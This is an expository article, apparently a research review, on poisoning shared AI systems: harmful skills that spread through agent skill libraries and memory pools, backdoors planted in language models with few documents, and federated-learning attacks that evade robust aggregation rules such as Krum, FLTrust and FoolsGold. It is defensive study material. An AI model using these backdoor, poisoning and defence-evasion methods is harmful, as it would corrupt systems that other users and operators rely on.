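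Three variations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro help to explain the result:

- Without the misleading framing, the model still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks, compared with 41.8% with it. An honest programmer's bug could presumably spread in the same way.
- With one planted skill instead of eight, the rate was 19.6%.
- With eight planted skills and only 64 ordinary ones, the rate rose to 60.1%, because the planted skills had less competition in the search results.

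Wu and colleagues ran the system for five rounds to test whether copies could sustain the infection. After each round, newly written skills replaced half of the library's non-planted skills. In one version of the test, the researchers also removed the planted skills after the first round. The share of tasks that produced a new harmful skill still rose from about a third to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. It rose slightly to 29.4% with Gemma 4, held steady with Devstral, and declined slowly with GPT-OSS. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, it immediately fell back to baseline.

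Wu and colleagues explain these differences with a model from the study of epidemics. The average number of harmful skills that one harmful skill leaves in the next round is

ρ = c × q × φ

where q is the number of tasks that retrieve it, c is the share of those tasks on which the agent copies it, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. For example, if four tasks retrieve a harmful skill, 40% of them copy it and 70% of the copies stay, then ρ is 1.12 and the number tends to grow. If only two tasks retrieve it, ρ is 0.56 and the infection dies out.

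This explains why the model that copied most did not have the most lasting infection. DeepSeek copied harmful code more readily than Gemma did, but it wrote skills so specific to one task that later searches stopped finding them. Gemma and Qwen wrote general helpers that kept matching new tasks. The general lessons that make a pool useful are also the most likely to keep an error in circulation. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because it wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would last. Wu and colleagues think DeepSeek's copies crowded one another out of the search results.

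In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on how to repair later entries derived from a bad one. Wu and colleagues focused on stopping the copying by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt to distrust the kind of framing the attack uses. This cut the rate to 1.8% or less in the main tests, with no significant loss in completed tasks. It would probably not help with an ordinary bug, which has no such framing.

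Another proposal is to keep agent-written skills out of search until a curator has signed them. This would stop the copying whichever model the agents use, but a vendor would have to review each skill before other customers could use it.

### Memory Contagion: a bias that spread on one model

A bias toward long answers can spread, just as a false claim or harmful code can. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), one agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured length chose which to save. A second agent, with no such evaluator, then used the saved answers as its memory. Liu measured how much the second agent's behaviour differed from that of an agent with an unbiased memory, on a scale where zero means no difference.

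With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 when the answers went into memory unchanged and 2.03 when a language model summarised them first. Summarising removes much of this bias because it shortens the text. The distance was zero with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

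Liu reports "no observed safe threshold" for the share of biased memories. The lowest share tested was 20%, far more than one customer would normally contribute to a large pool. With V4-Chat, the distance was 1.2 at 20%, 3.8 at 40% and 9.7 when every memory was biased. A straight line through the results at 20% and 40% would reach zero at about 11%, so the data are compatible with a safe threshold below 20%. The biased answers were only slightly longer than the unbiased ones, averaging 298 words against 290, so this tested a very mild bias.

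### MAPLE-Guard: from private memory to the shared pool

In systems such as cq, a note starts in a private store and may later move to a shared one. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies how an attacker can use that move in a team of agents. The attacker's agent saves a note that reads like useful experience. If the task goes well, the system may promote the note to shared memory. Some rounds later, an agent that never exchanged messages with the attacker's agent retrieves the note and acts on it. A filter that checks only messages between agents would miss this.

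The MAPLE-Guard defence checks a note when an agent saves it, when the system promotes it, when a search retrieves it and when a different agent is about to use it. Fixed rules score the note's origin, its path through the system and its wording. MAPLE-Guard also keeps a trust score for each note, which rises or falls with the results of the tasks that used it.

In the main tests, three of eight agents were attackers, and each run had 200 tasks and three rounds. The table shows the percentage of honest agents' final outputs that both used a poisoned memory and failed the task.

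| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-122B, no guard | Qwen3.5-122B, guard | Gemma 4 31B, no guard | Gemma 4 31B, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, MMLU | 51.4 | 0.3 | 75.1 | 5.8 |
| Long chat histories, LongMemEval | 38.2 | 0.9 | 67.8 | 0.7 |
| App actions, AppWorld | 34.7 | 0.2 | 68.8 | 0.0 |
| Common-sense questions, CSQA | 37.7 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 21.8 |
| Tool use, InjecAgent | 20.6 | 4.9 | 84.4 | 56.1 |

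The guard nearly eliminated this damage on AppWorld and LongMemEval, but much of it remained on the common-sense questions and in Gemma's tool use. The common-sense result is also weaker than it looks, because the test software set some of the risk information according to which agents were attackers. On LongMemEval with Gemma, blocking poisoned notes cut damage to 0.7% but raised the share of tasks completed correctly only from 38.2% to 42.3%. Without any attack, the guard lowered task success by at most 1.5 points.

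Removing the check on promotion to shared memory did more harm than removing any other single check. When Xiong and colleagues removed it on LongMemEval, damage rose from 0.9% to 14.5%, and task success fell from 73.6% to 60.0%. This is probably because a promoted note can mislead every agent rather than just one.

The guard helped much less in bigger groups. With 30 agents, it reduced damage only from 26.5% to 23.2%, and with 50 agents from 24.3% to 21.8%. The proportion of attackers stayed the same, so these groups also had more attackers. A vendor's pool would have far more users than these groups had agents, though probably a smaller proportion of attackers.

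The trust scores also depended on reliable feedback about which tasks had succeeded. In the main tests, that feedback came from the benchmarks' answers. When the researchers withheld it on AppWorld with Gemma, task success fell from 88.4% to 67.7% and damage rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. A vendor without an answer key would have to judge success from the sessions themselves, and in the Stripe illustration, 54 of the 60 sessions that relied on the false note looked successful.

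## What one participant can do to a jointly trained model

Long before companies pooled their agents' memories, researchers studying federated learning measured how much damage one contributor can do to a system that thousands of people build together. In federated learning, many participants train one model together, and each keeps their own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for phone data that is too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. An attacker in this system is in much the same position as a malicious customer of a pooled memory. But the federated server combines contributions by simple arithmetic, so it is possible to calculate how much each one counts.

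### The arithmetic of averaging

In each round, the server sends the current model to a group of participants. Each participant trains it a little further on their own data and sends back an update, which lists the changes that this training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. If w is the current model, wᵢ is participant i's version after training, and m participants take part, then

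new model = w + (1/m) × [(w₁ − w) + (w₂ − w) + … + (wₘ − w)]

Suppose a model is trained by 100 participants, one of its parameters is 2.00, and an attacker wants it to be 3.00. If the attacker sends an update of +1, the server divides it by 100 and the parameter moves to 2.01. But if the server accepts updates of any size, the attacker can send +100, which is +1 after the division and moves the parameter to 3.00, give or take the average change from the other 99. Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the attacker gets almost exactly the model they wanted. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement.

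The obvious remedy is to cap the size of each update, measured as the length of the vector of all its changes. The server shrinks any update longer than the cap, C, to length C. One of 100 participants can then move the model by at most C/100 per round. With a cap of 1, the attacker in the example can move the parameter only from 2.00 to 2.01 in one round, and would need 100 rounds to reach 3.00 even if no honest update pulled it back.

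This calculation assumes that every participant's update has equal weight. Many systems instead weight each update by the amount of data behind it, and the server must rely on the participant to report that amount. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, point out that one identity can dominate the average by declaring a large sample. If 99 honest participants hold 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,900, the attacker gets half the total weight and can move the model by C/2 per round.

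### Backdoors planted by a single participant

Some attackers only want the model to perform badly. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever an input has a particular feature. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its overall accuracy barely changes and the people running the system are unlikely to notice the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a model that sorted photographs learned to label cars with an unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. In the second, a model that predicts the next word learned to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker multiplied their update by 100 in both cases. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) aimed only to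 make a model mistake one particular picture of a sandal for a sneaker. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that honest participants rarely or never have. They taught an image model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a model that rates the mood of tweets to rate praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

| Experiment | Participants (chosen per round) | Attacker's part | Effect |
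|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, photographs | 100 (10) | One participant, one round | Backdoor works almost 100% of the time at once, then fades unevenly |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next word | About 80,000 (100) | One participant, one round | Almost 100% at once; even a weak backdoor lasts over 20 rounds |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next word | About 80,000 (100) | 8 participants, whenever chosen | 50% on average over 100 rounds |
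| Bhagoji and colleagues, clothing pictures | 10 (10) | One participant, every round | Model is confidently wrong about the sandal after round 3 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, clothing pictures | 100 (10) | One participant, whenever chosen | Backdoor is missing after some rounds with only honest updates |
| Wang and colleagues, five tasks | 200 to 80,000 (10 to 100) | 0.5–1% of participants | Backdoor enters gradually |

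Bagdasaryan and colleagues got their near-perfect scores on photographs from a narrow test, which used only rotated and cropped copies of three pictures. They also found that backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, while those planted when the model was close to converging tended to last. Backdoors that resembled other participants' data also faded sooner. The green-car backdoor was weaker than the one for cars in front of a striped wall, probably because honest participants had more pictures like the green cars.

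In most of these experiments, the attacker rewrites the update itself, which means taking control of the training software. A customer of a pooled memory has no such control and can only supply misleading material for the normal process to learn from. The federated equivalent is data poisoning, and in the two 2018 studies it was far weaker. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal, with no effect on the shared model. On the next-word task, data poisoning needed at least 400 attackers to match what 8 achieved by model replacement. (That is the number in the introduction to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper. The results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be 2,000.)

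Wang and colleagues showed that data poisoning works much better when the target is rare. The honest participants had no pictures of Southwest planes, so their updates did little to correct the false label, and the attacker could build up the backdoor in small steps. By attacking once every ten rounds, the attacker got past a cap on update size with poisoned data alone. The backdoor was weaker but still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the rare pictures, correctly labelled, and weaker again when they held 90%. Correct records about MINJA's victim seem to have protected agents in the same way.

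Size caps can also make the model less accurate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested caps combined with random noise, in rounds of 1,000 participants. Attackers who made up 5% of a round could still plant some of their sentences, although five of the ten sentences needed larger updates than one of the caps allowed. Caps tight enough to stop the attack completely made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words.

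### Do these attacks matter in real systems?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this research had exaggerated the danger. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard uses federated learning and has about a billion installations. Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to a quarter of participants, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy the phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent a network of hacked ones, and then keep the malicious code working as the app changed. The paper considers 0.01% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who alter updates and 0.1% for those who only poison data.

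They tested attacks at these levels on three datasets, with between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated participants. Data poisoning by 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only from 86.6% to 85.1%, even though the server averaged the updates without any protection. When the server capped update size, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of participants compromised. More elaborate rules, such as Krum and trimmed means, did no better. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also made data poisoning almost harmless. A vendor could copy this limit fairly directly by capping the number of records each customer can add to the pool.

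Their attackers wanted only to lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker with a backdoor wants accuracy to stay the same, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite the best defences of the time. A false lesson about Stripe resembles a backdoor more than a general loss of quality, because it affects only one kind of task.

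Shejwalkar and colleagues also make the unprotected system look safer than it is by reporting the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Their largest simulation chose 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants are attackers, one is chosen about once every 200 rounds, and the chance that at least one is chosen during training is 92%. They note that, with plain averaging, a single appearance by an attacker who alters updates prevents any further learning. The small losses they report for that attack may therefore largely reflect how good the model had become before the first attacker was chosen. An operator who had kept no earlier copy would be left with the ruined model. This objection does not apply to their results when they capped the size of each update, because the cap limits the damage any single update can do.

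They also assume that the service already keeps out Sybil identities, the extra accounts that one attacker controls. They reason that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its sign-up process before it uses federated learning. That is reasonable for phones, where each fake participant needs a device or something that passes for one, but a new account with an agent vendor may need only an email address. Many vendors also have too few customers for the percentages to be meaningful, since 0.1% of 1,000 customers is one customer.

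### What newer work adds

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) supports Shejwalkar and colleagues. Some simulations place at least four malicious participants in every round. If the server chooses 10 out of 100 participants at random, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of them to be 99% sure that at least four are chosen in a given round. This criticism applies to attacks that need several malicious participants at once, but model replacement needs only one participant in one well-timed round. In the same system, a single malicious participant has a 10% chance of being chosen in each round and a 99.5% chance of being chosen at least once in 50 rounds.

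*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, because the attacker needs so much control over what they submit. It considers slow poisoning more realistic, and adds that a lone participant's backdoor may vanish as the model keeps learning from others. By contrast, *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which compromised participants never communicate with one another. The attacker needs no central server to direct them, and if the defenders find a few, the rest can continue. Its example of an attack on Gboard is hypothetical.

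Tertulino and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption about Sybils fails. They divided real intensive-care records among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, and then added fake hospitals. A cap on the size of each update protected the model when the fakes sent random numbers. The cap and three more sophisticated rules failed when half the participants were fakes that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. These fakes sent updates no larger than honest ones, so a size limit could not distinguish them. The cap still limited each fake hospital to a small share of influence over the model, but the attacker controlled many of them.

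None of this shows how often attacks on deployed systems succeed, but it suggests that the dispute is largely about which attacker to expect. A cap on the size of each participant's update is probably enough against someone who has a few hacked phones and wants to spoil a keyboard used by a billion people. It offers much less protection against someone who can open accounts freely and wants to change how the model handles one rare input.

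### 250 poisoned documents

Percentages can also be misleading in ordinary training, where one company collects all the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

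The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who planned to poison a fixed percentage of the text would have prepared over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest, without needing the extra ones.

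Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during training. Their result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model a convincing false belief. They also found with two other backdoors that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, added by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on a finished model), made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The number needed will vary by backdoor, so 250 is not a general threshold.

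The clean text could not dilute the backdoor because it didn't contain the trigger, so a model learns nothing from it about what should follow that phrase, however much it reads. The records planted in SkillClaw probably benefited in the same way, because the honest records didn't cover the same subject. Neither experiment shows what happens when honest data contradict the attacker, but Wang and colleagues' results with planes suggest that even a modest amount of contradiction helps.

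### Averaging compared with retrieval

Suppose 100 customers contribute to a shared system, and one of them, the web shop, contributes the false claim about Stripe's 200 responses. In federated learning with a size cap, the shop's update gets a hundredth of the weight, and the other 99 updates counteract it wherever their data cover the same subject. In a pooled memory, the charity's agent retrieves five notes, and if the shop's note is among them, the agent reads all of it. The note's influence isn't divided by 100, so the attacker avoids the difficult task of cancelling that division, which model replacement requires. That is why PoisonedRAG could succeed with five texts among millions.

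A size cap has no simple equivalent for text. The vendor could limit the length of a note, but "200 means success" is already short, and halving its length would not halve its harm. The vendor would have to limit something else, such as how many of the five places one customer can fill.

A note in a memory pool affects only the tasks that retrieve it, while an averaged update changes the model that everyone uses for every task. A pool therefore limits general damage better than joint training does, though it is worse at containing a targeted lie. Someone who fills a pool with nonsense will mostly produce notes that no search returns, but could do real harm to an unprotected federated system with a single very large update.

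Distillation resembles averaging in that a model turns many customers' records into one skill, but it does not weight the records equally. In an average, three records out of 30 would have a tenth of the weight. In the SkillClaw experiment, the planted behaviour either appeared in the skill or did not. An instruction to skip a safety check can't be scaled down to match the share of records that support it. The skill could include a note that the check is disputed, but only if the distiller had detected the dispute.

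Text is easier to inspect than a model update. An update to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word model is a list of changes to 10 million parameters, and nobody can see a backdoor by reading it. Honest updates also vary widely because people type different things, which makes a malicious one harder to spot. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects private data by showing the server only the combined update. The finished model is no easier to check. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network departs from its correct behaviour anywhere is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

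A reviewer can read the Stripe note in a few seconds and check it against Stripe's documentation, and the vendor can record who contributed it. But the note looks innocent to a reader who does not know how Stripe behaves, just as the fake compliance policies in *The Misattribution Gap* looked innocent to two safety classifiers. The advantage of text therefore depends on the vendor checking whether the claims are true, which may not happen when a pool fills automatically from everyday use.

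The two systems also differ in what happens after the attacker leaves. A federated model usually keeps learning from honest participants, whose updates gradually overwrite the backdoor, so an attacker who wants it to last must keep coming back. In a made-up example, if each honest round removes 5% of a backdoor's remaining strength, less than 8% is left after 50 rounds. Souly and colleagues saw a similar decline when they continued to train their German-switching model on clean text, though it was slow and its speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

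A note in a pool does not weaken in this way. The shop's sentence will read the same in a year, and it will stay in the search results until somebody removes it or better-matching notes push it out. Its influence may grow if the pool also stores sessions that relied on it.

A bad note is easier to remove from a memory pool than a bad update is from a trained model, at least at first. The vendor can delete the shop's note, and the next search will not return it. With a trained model, the server would normally have to restore a copy from before the attack and repeat every later round, and with secure aggregation it might not know whose update to leave out. But once a distiller has turned the pooled note into part of a skill, deleting the note doesn't change the skill.

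## Aggregation rules that tolerate bad participants

A cap on update size limits how far one participant can pull an average, but the bad update is still included in it. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that mostly ignores values far from the rest. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or a fault, and rate a rule by how many Byzantine participants it tolerates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a weighted average without a size cap tolerates none.

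### Six numbers, one of them extreme

Suppose six participants each propose a change to one parameter of a shared model. Five are honest and propose 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The sixth is an attacker and proposes 61.

- The mean of all six is 66 / 6 = 11.
- The median is halfway between the two middle values, 1.0 and 1.2, so it is 1.1.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other four, which gives 4.5 / 4 = 1.125.

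The last two results would stay the same if the attacker sent six million. They would also stay the same if the attacker sent 1.4, but the plain mean would then be 1.07, closer to the honest average than either of them. Robust rules protect against extreme values, but they can do slightly worse than averaging when the attacker sends a moderate one.

A real model has many parameters. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, apply both rules to each parameter separately. If xᵢⱼ is participant i's value for parameter j and there are n participants, then

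median: yⱼ = median of x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ

trimmed mean: yⱼ = (sum of the values left after dropping the k largest and k smallest) / (n − 2k)

The median tolerates any number of bad participants below half. The trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest values, tolerates up to k, so the operator has to guess an upper limit in advance. Yin and colleagues tested both on a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained by 40 machines, 5% of which used data with wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

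### Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, looks at each update as a whole and selects one of them. If the server expects at most f bad participants, Krum gives update xᵢ the score

s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

and picks the update with the lowest score. In the example with f = 1, it compares each number with its three nearest neighbours. The number 1.2 wins with a score of 0.17, while 61 scores over 10,000.

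A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can beat it. Suppose eight honest participants send 1 and one attacker sends 101. If a second attacker sends about 12, which is then the average of all ten values, the rule picks that update. Krum ignores the farthest updates, so the decoy at 101 no longer helps the second attacker.

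Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of bad ones. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and that they vary little compared with the size of the ideal update. With 100 participants and ten bad ones, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the ideal update to be less than about 1/21 of the ideal update's length. This condition becomes hard to meet late in training, when the ideal update is close to zero but the random variation remains.

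Distance is also an unreliable way to identify bad updates in large models. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each value in an honest update differs from the honest average by about 0.01, independently of the others. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. If an attacker sends the honest average with a single parameter changed by 5, that update is only about 11 from each honest one. Krum would select it, even though the changed parameter is off by 500 times the normal variation.

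*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to close this gap. Bulyan runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has n − 2f updates. For each parameter it then computes

yⱼ = average of the n − 4f selected values closest to their median

The second step removes the one wild parameter, but Bulyan needs more honest participants than the other rules.

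| Rule | Condition | Most bad participants among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | f < n/2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ k and k < n/2 | 49 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 |

A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proves that Multi-Krum's output can jump. When two updates tie for the last place in the average, a tiny change to either can swap one for the other. If the average includes five updates and the two tied updates differ by 1 in some parameter, the swap moves that parameter's average by 0.2.

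### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

The conditions in the table limit how wrong a rule can be in one round, but small errors can add up over many rounds. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), all the attackers send the same slightly shifted update, close enough to the honest ones to pass as honest. The attackers do not need to see anyone else's data, since they can estimate the honest average and spread from the data on the machines they control.

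Suppose 24 of 50 participants are corrupt. A majority is 26 values, so the attackers control the median if just two honest values lie beyond theirs. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attackers can shift each parameter by 1.75 standard deviations and still expect two honest values to lie further out. Counting only the 26 honest participants gives a smaller shift, about 1.4, but a shift of one standard deviation did serious damage in their tests.

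The next table shows two of their tests on CIFAR-10, with 51 participants. The middle column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the 59.6% reached without an attack. The last column shows results for attackers who instead planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern of bright pixels.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy, 20% attackers (%) | Backdoor success, 24% attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28 | 7.3 |
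| Trimmed mean | 45 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | 52 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 66 | 95.1 |

Plain averaging did best in both tests. It diluted the shift among all the participants, while Krum often adopted the attackers' entire update. But a single participant can still control a plain average by sending a huge update. Baruch and colleagues also found stronger settings of the backdoor attack that worked every time against plain averaging on handwritten digits. They suggest that an attacker who does not know the server's rule could use one participant against averaging and the rest against the robust rules.

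The median can even have the opposite sign from the honest average. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest participant. Krum can fail with a single attacker. When Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a group of ten, Krum selected the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

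Fang and colleagues turned this kind of attack into a general method in 2020. The attacker works out what the server's rule would do with honest updates, then searches for malicious updates that push the rule's output as far as possible in the opposite direction. The attack is tailored to each rule. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the version for Krum raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

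### FLTrust: a small trusted dataset

Cao and colleagues argue that these rules fail because the server has nothing it can trust. Any participant might be malicious, so all the server can do is compare them with one another. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, often fewer than 100 examples, and trains on it to get its own update g₀. It then scores each participant's update gᵢ by direction:

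trustᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

The server rescales every update to the length of its own update, g₀, then averages them, weighting each by trust. Rescaling removes the advantage of a huge update, and an update that points away from g₀ gets no weight.

On one version of the handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of participants were malicious, worked together and tailored their attack to FLTrust. Plain averaging has the same error rate when nobody attacks. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on FLTrust's error that holds for any number of malicious participants. But the limit weakens as the number of parameters grows relative to the size of the trusted dataset, so it guarantees little for a large model with 100 trusted examples. The proof also assumes the trusted data and every participant's data come from the same distribution.

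That assumption matters because the server can only check what its own data cover. Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's data cover only the first, so g₀ = (1, 0). An honest participant whose data cover both sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a trust score of 0.8. Another honest participant, whose data cover only the second parameter, sends (0, 1) and gets zero. An attacker sends (0.6, −0.8), which agrees with the server on the direction of the first parameter but reverses the honest change to the second, and gets 0.6. The weighted average is (0.71, 0), so the attacker has cancelled the honest change to the second parameter.

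### FoolsGold: suspicion of participants who agree

FoolsGold looks for Sybil identities, and it needs neither trusted data nor a guess at the number of attackers. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoned that accounts with a shared malicious goal will send more similar updates than honest participants with different data. The server adds up each participant's past updates into a history Hᵢ and gives the participant a weight based on

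1 − (highest cosine similarity between Hᵢ and any other participant's history)

FoolsGold also reduces the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil, and pushes the weights towards zero or one. In one test, it stopped 990 Sybils from outweighing ten honest participants. Adding Sybils made them easier to detect, because more histories matched.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. They also describe how Sybils could evade detection by adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from another. The noise makes the two updates look different but cancels out when they are summed, so the full malicious effect remains.

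### When honest participants differ

A large honest majority may not protect a shared model from poisoning. In their opening experiment, Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding examples of only one digit, and then added attackers who labelled 1s as 7s. The model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two. Ten of the twelve participants were still honest, but only one of those ten had any 1s, and the two attackers outweighed that participant.

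Robust aggregation rules can make poisoning worse when honest participants have different data. Honest updates then lie far apart, while updates from Sybils with the same poisoned data lie close together, so Multi-Krum tends to discard the honest ones as outliers. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum performed especially badly in this setting, even though they gave it the exact number of Sybils.

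Theorists call such differences heterogeneity and measure them in several ways. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) takes the model that best serves all the honest participants together and averages the squared size of the change that each participant's own data would favour. This measure is zero if the same model suits everyone. Guarantees for robust rules usually weaken as the honest updates spread out. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a robustness factor of 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which multiplies the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. With ten bad participants out of 100 (f = 10, n = 100), the factor is 6.75.

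A better rule could improve on that factor but could not remove the error. Suppose the server knows that at most ten of 100 participants are bad, and it receives 90 zeros and ten ones. The ones may come from ten attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. Or they may come from ten honest participants with unusual data, while ten attackers send zeros, in which case the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so in at least one case it is off by 0.055 or more. Collecting more data from each participant wouldn't help, because honest participants' data really does differ.

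Some error remains even when all honest participants draw their data from the same source. Yin and colleagues prove this for the task of estimating an average. They assume that each of n participants holds s independent samples from a normal distribution, with the same spread in each of d dimensions, and that each participant is bad with probability α. Whatever method the server uses, there is a fixed chance that its error is at least of the order of

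α/√s + √(d / (s n))

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more participants join. The first term comes from the attackers and does not shrink as more participants join. If 10% of participants are bad and every participant holds 100 samples, the first term is 0.01 with a hundred participants or a million. Attackers can hide within the random variation in each honest participant's data, so only more data per participant reduces this term.

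Some aggregation rules can become less accurate as models grow. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and trimmed mean can grow with √d, where d is the number of model parameters, if all that is known about honest updates is a limit on their variance in any direction. For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000. Better rules avoid this growth in theory, but according to *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023), practical versions split the updates into small chunks to save computation. The paper presents an attack that biases every chunk and brings back the factor of √d.

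### Fake hospitals

The hospital study by Tertulino and colleagues compares most of these rules on the same task. Its ten simulated hospitals had 546,028 adult admissions between them, with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%, so the honest participants differed a great deal. Fake hospitals joined in round 10 of 50. The study used AUC to measure how well the model ranked patients by risk of death, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

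Plain averaging scored about 0.87 without an attack. When the fake participants all sent the same random numbers, two among twelve participants lowered the score to 0.83, and five among fifteen lowered it to 0.57. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum held up against five, with the median scoring 0.89. This degree of heterogeneity evidently did not stop them from working.

They stopped working once half of the participants were fake, with one exception. The table shows scores with ten real and ten fake hospitals unless it gives another number.

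| Rule | Fakes send identical random numbers | Fakes add independent noise | Fakes train on real records with outcomes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.46 (with five fakes) | 0.89 |

Krum failed when the fakes were identical, because the fakes formed the tightest cluster. Independent noise spread them out, and Krum went back to choosing honest updates. But the same noise defeated FoolsGold, because the real hospitals now resembled one another more than the fakes did, so FoolsGold treated the real hospitals as Sybils. By round 26, five fakes had all the weight.

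With less noise, Krum and FoolsGold resisted the attack, but the median still produced a useless model. No amount of noise defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose an amount that defeats it. Reversed outcomes did the most damage against the three robust rules, whose scores fell far below chance. By then the fake participants made up half the group and were consistent with one another, so they taught the model to rank the safest patients as the most at risk.

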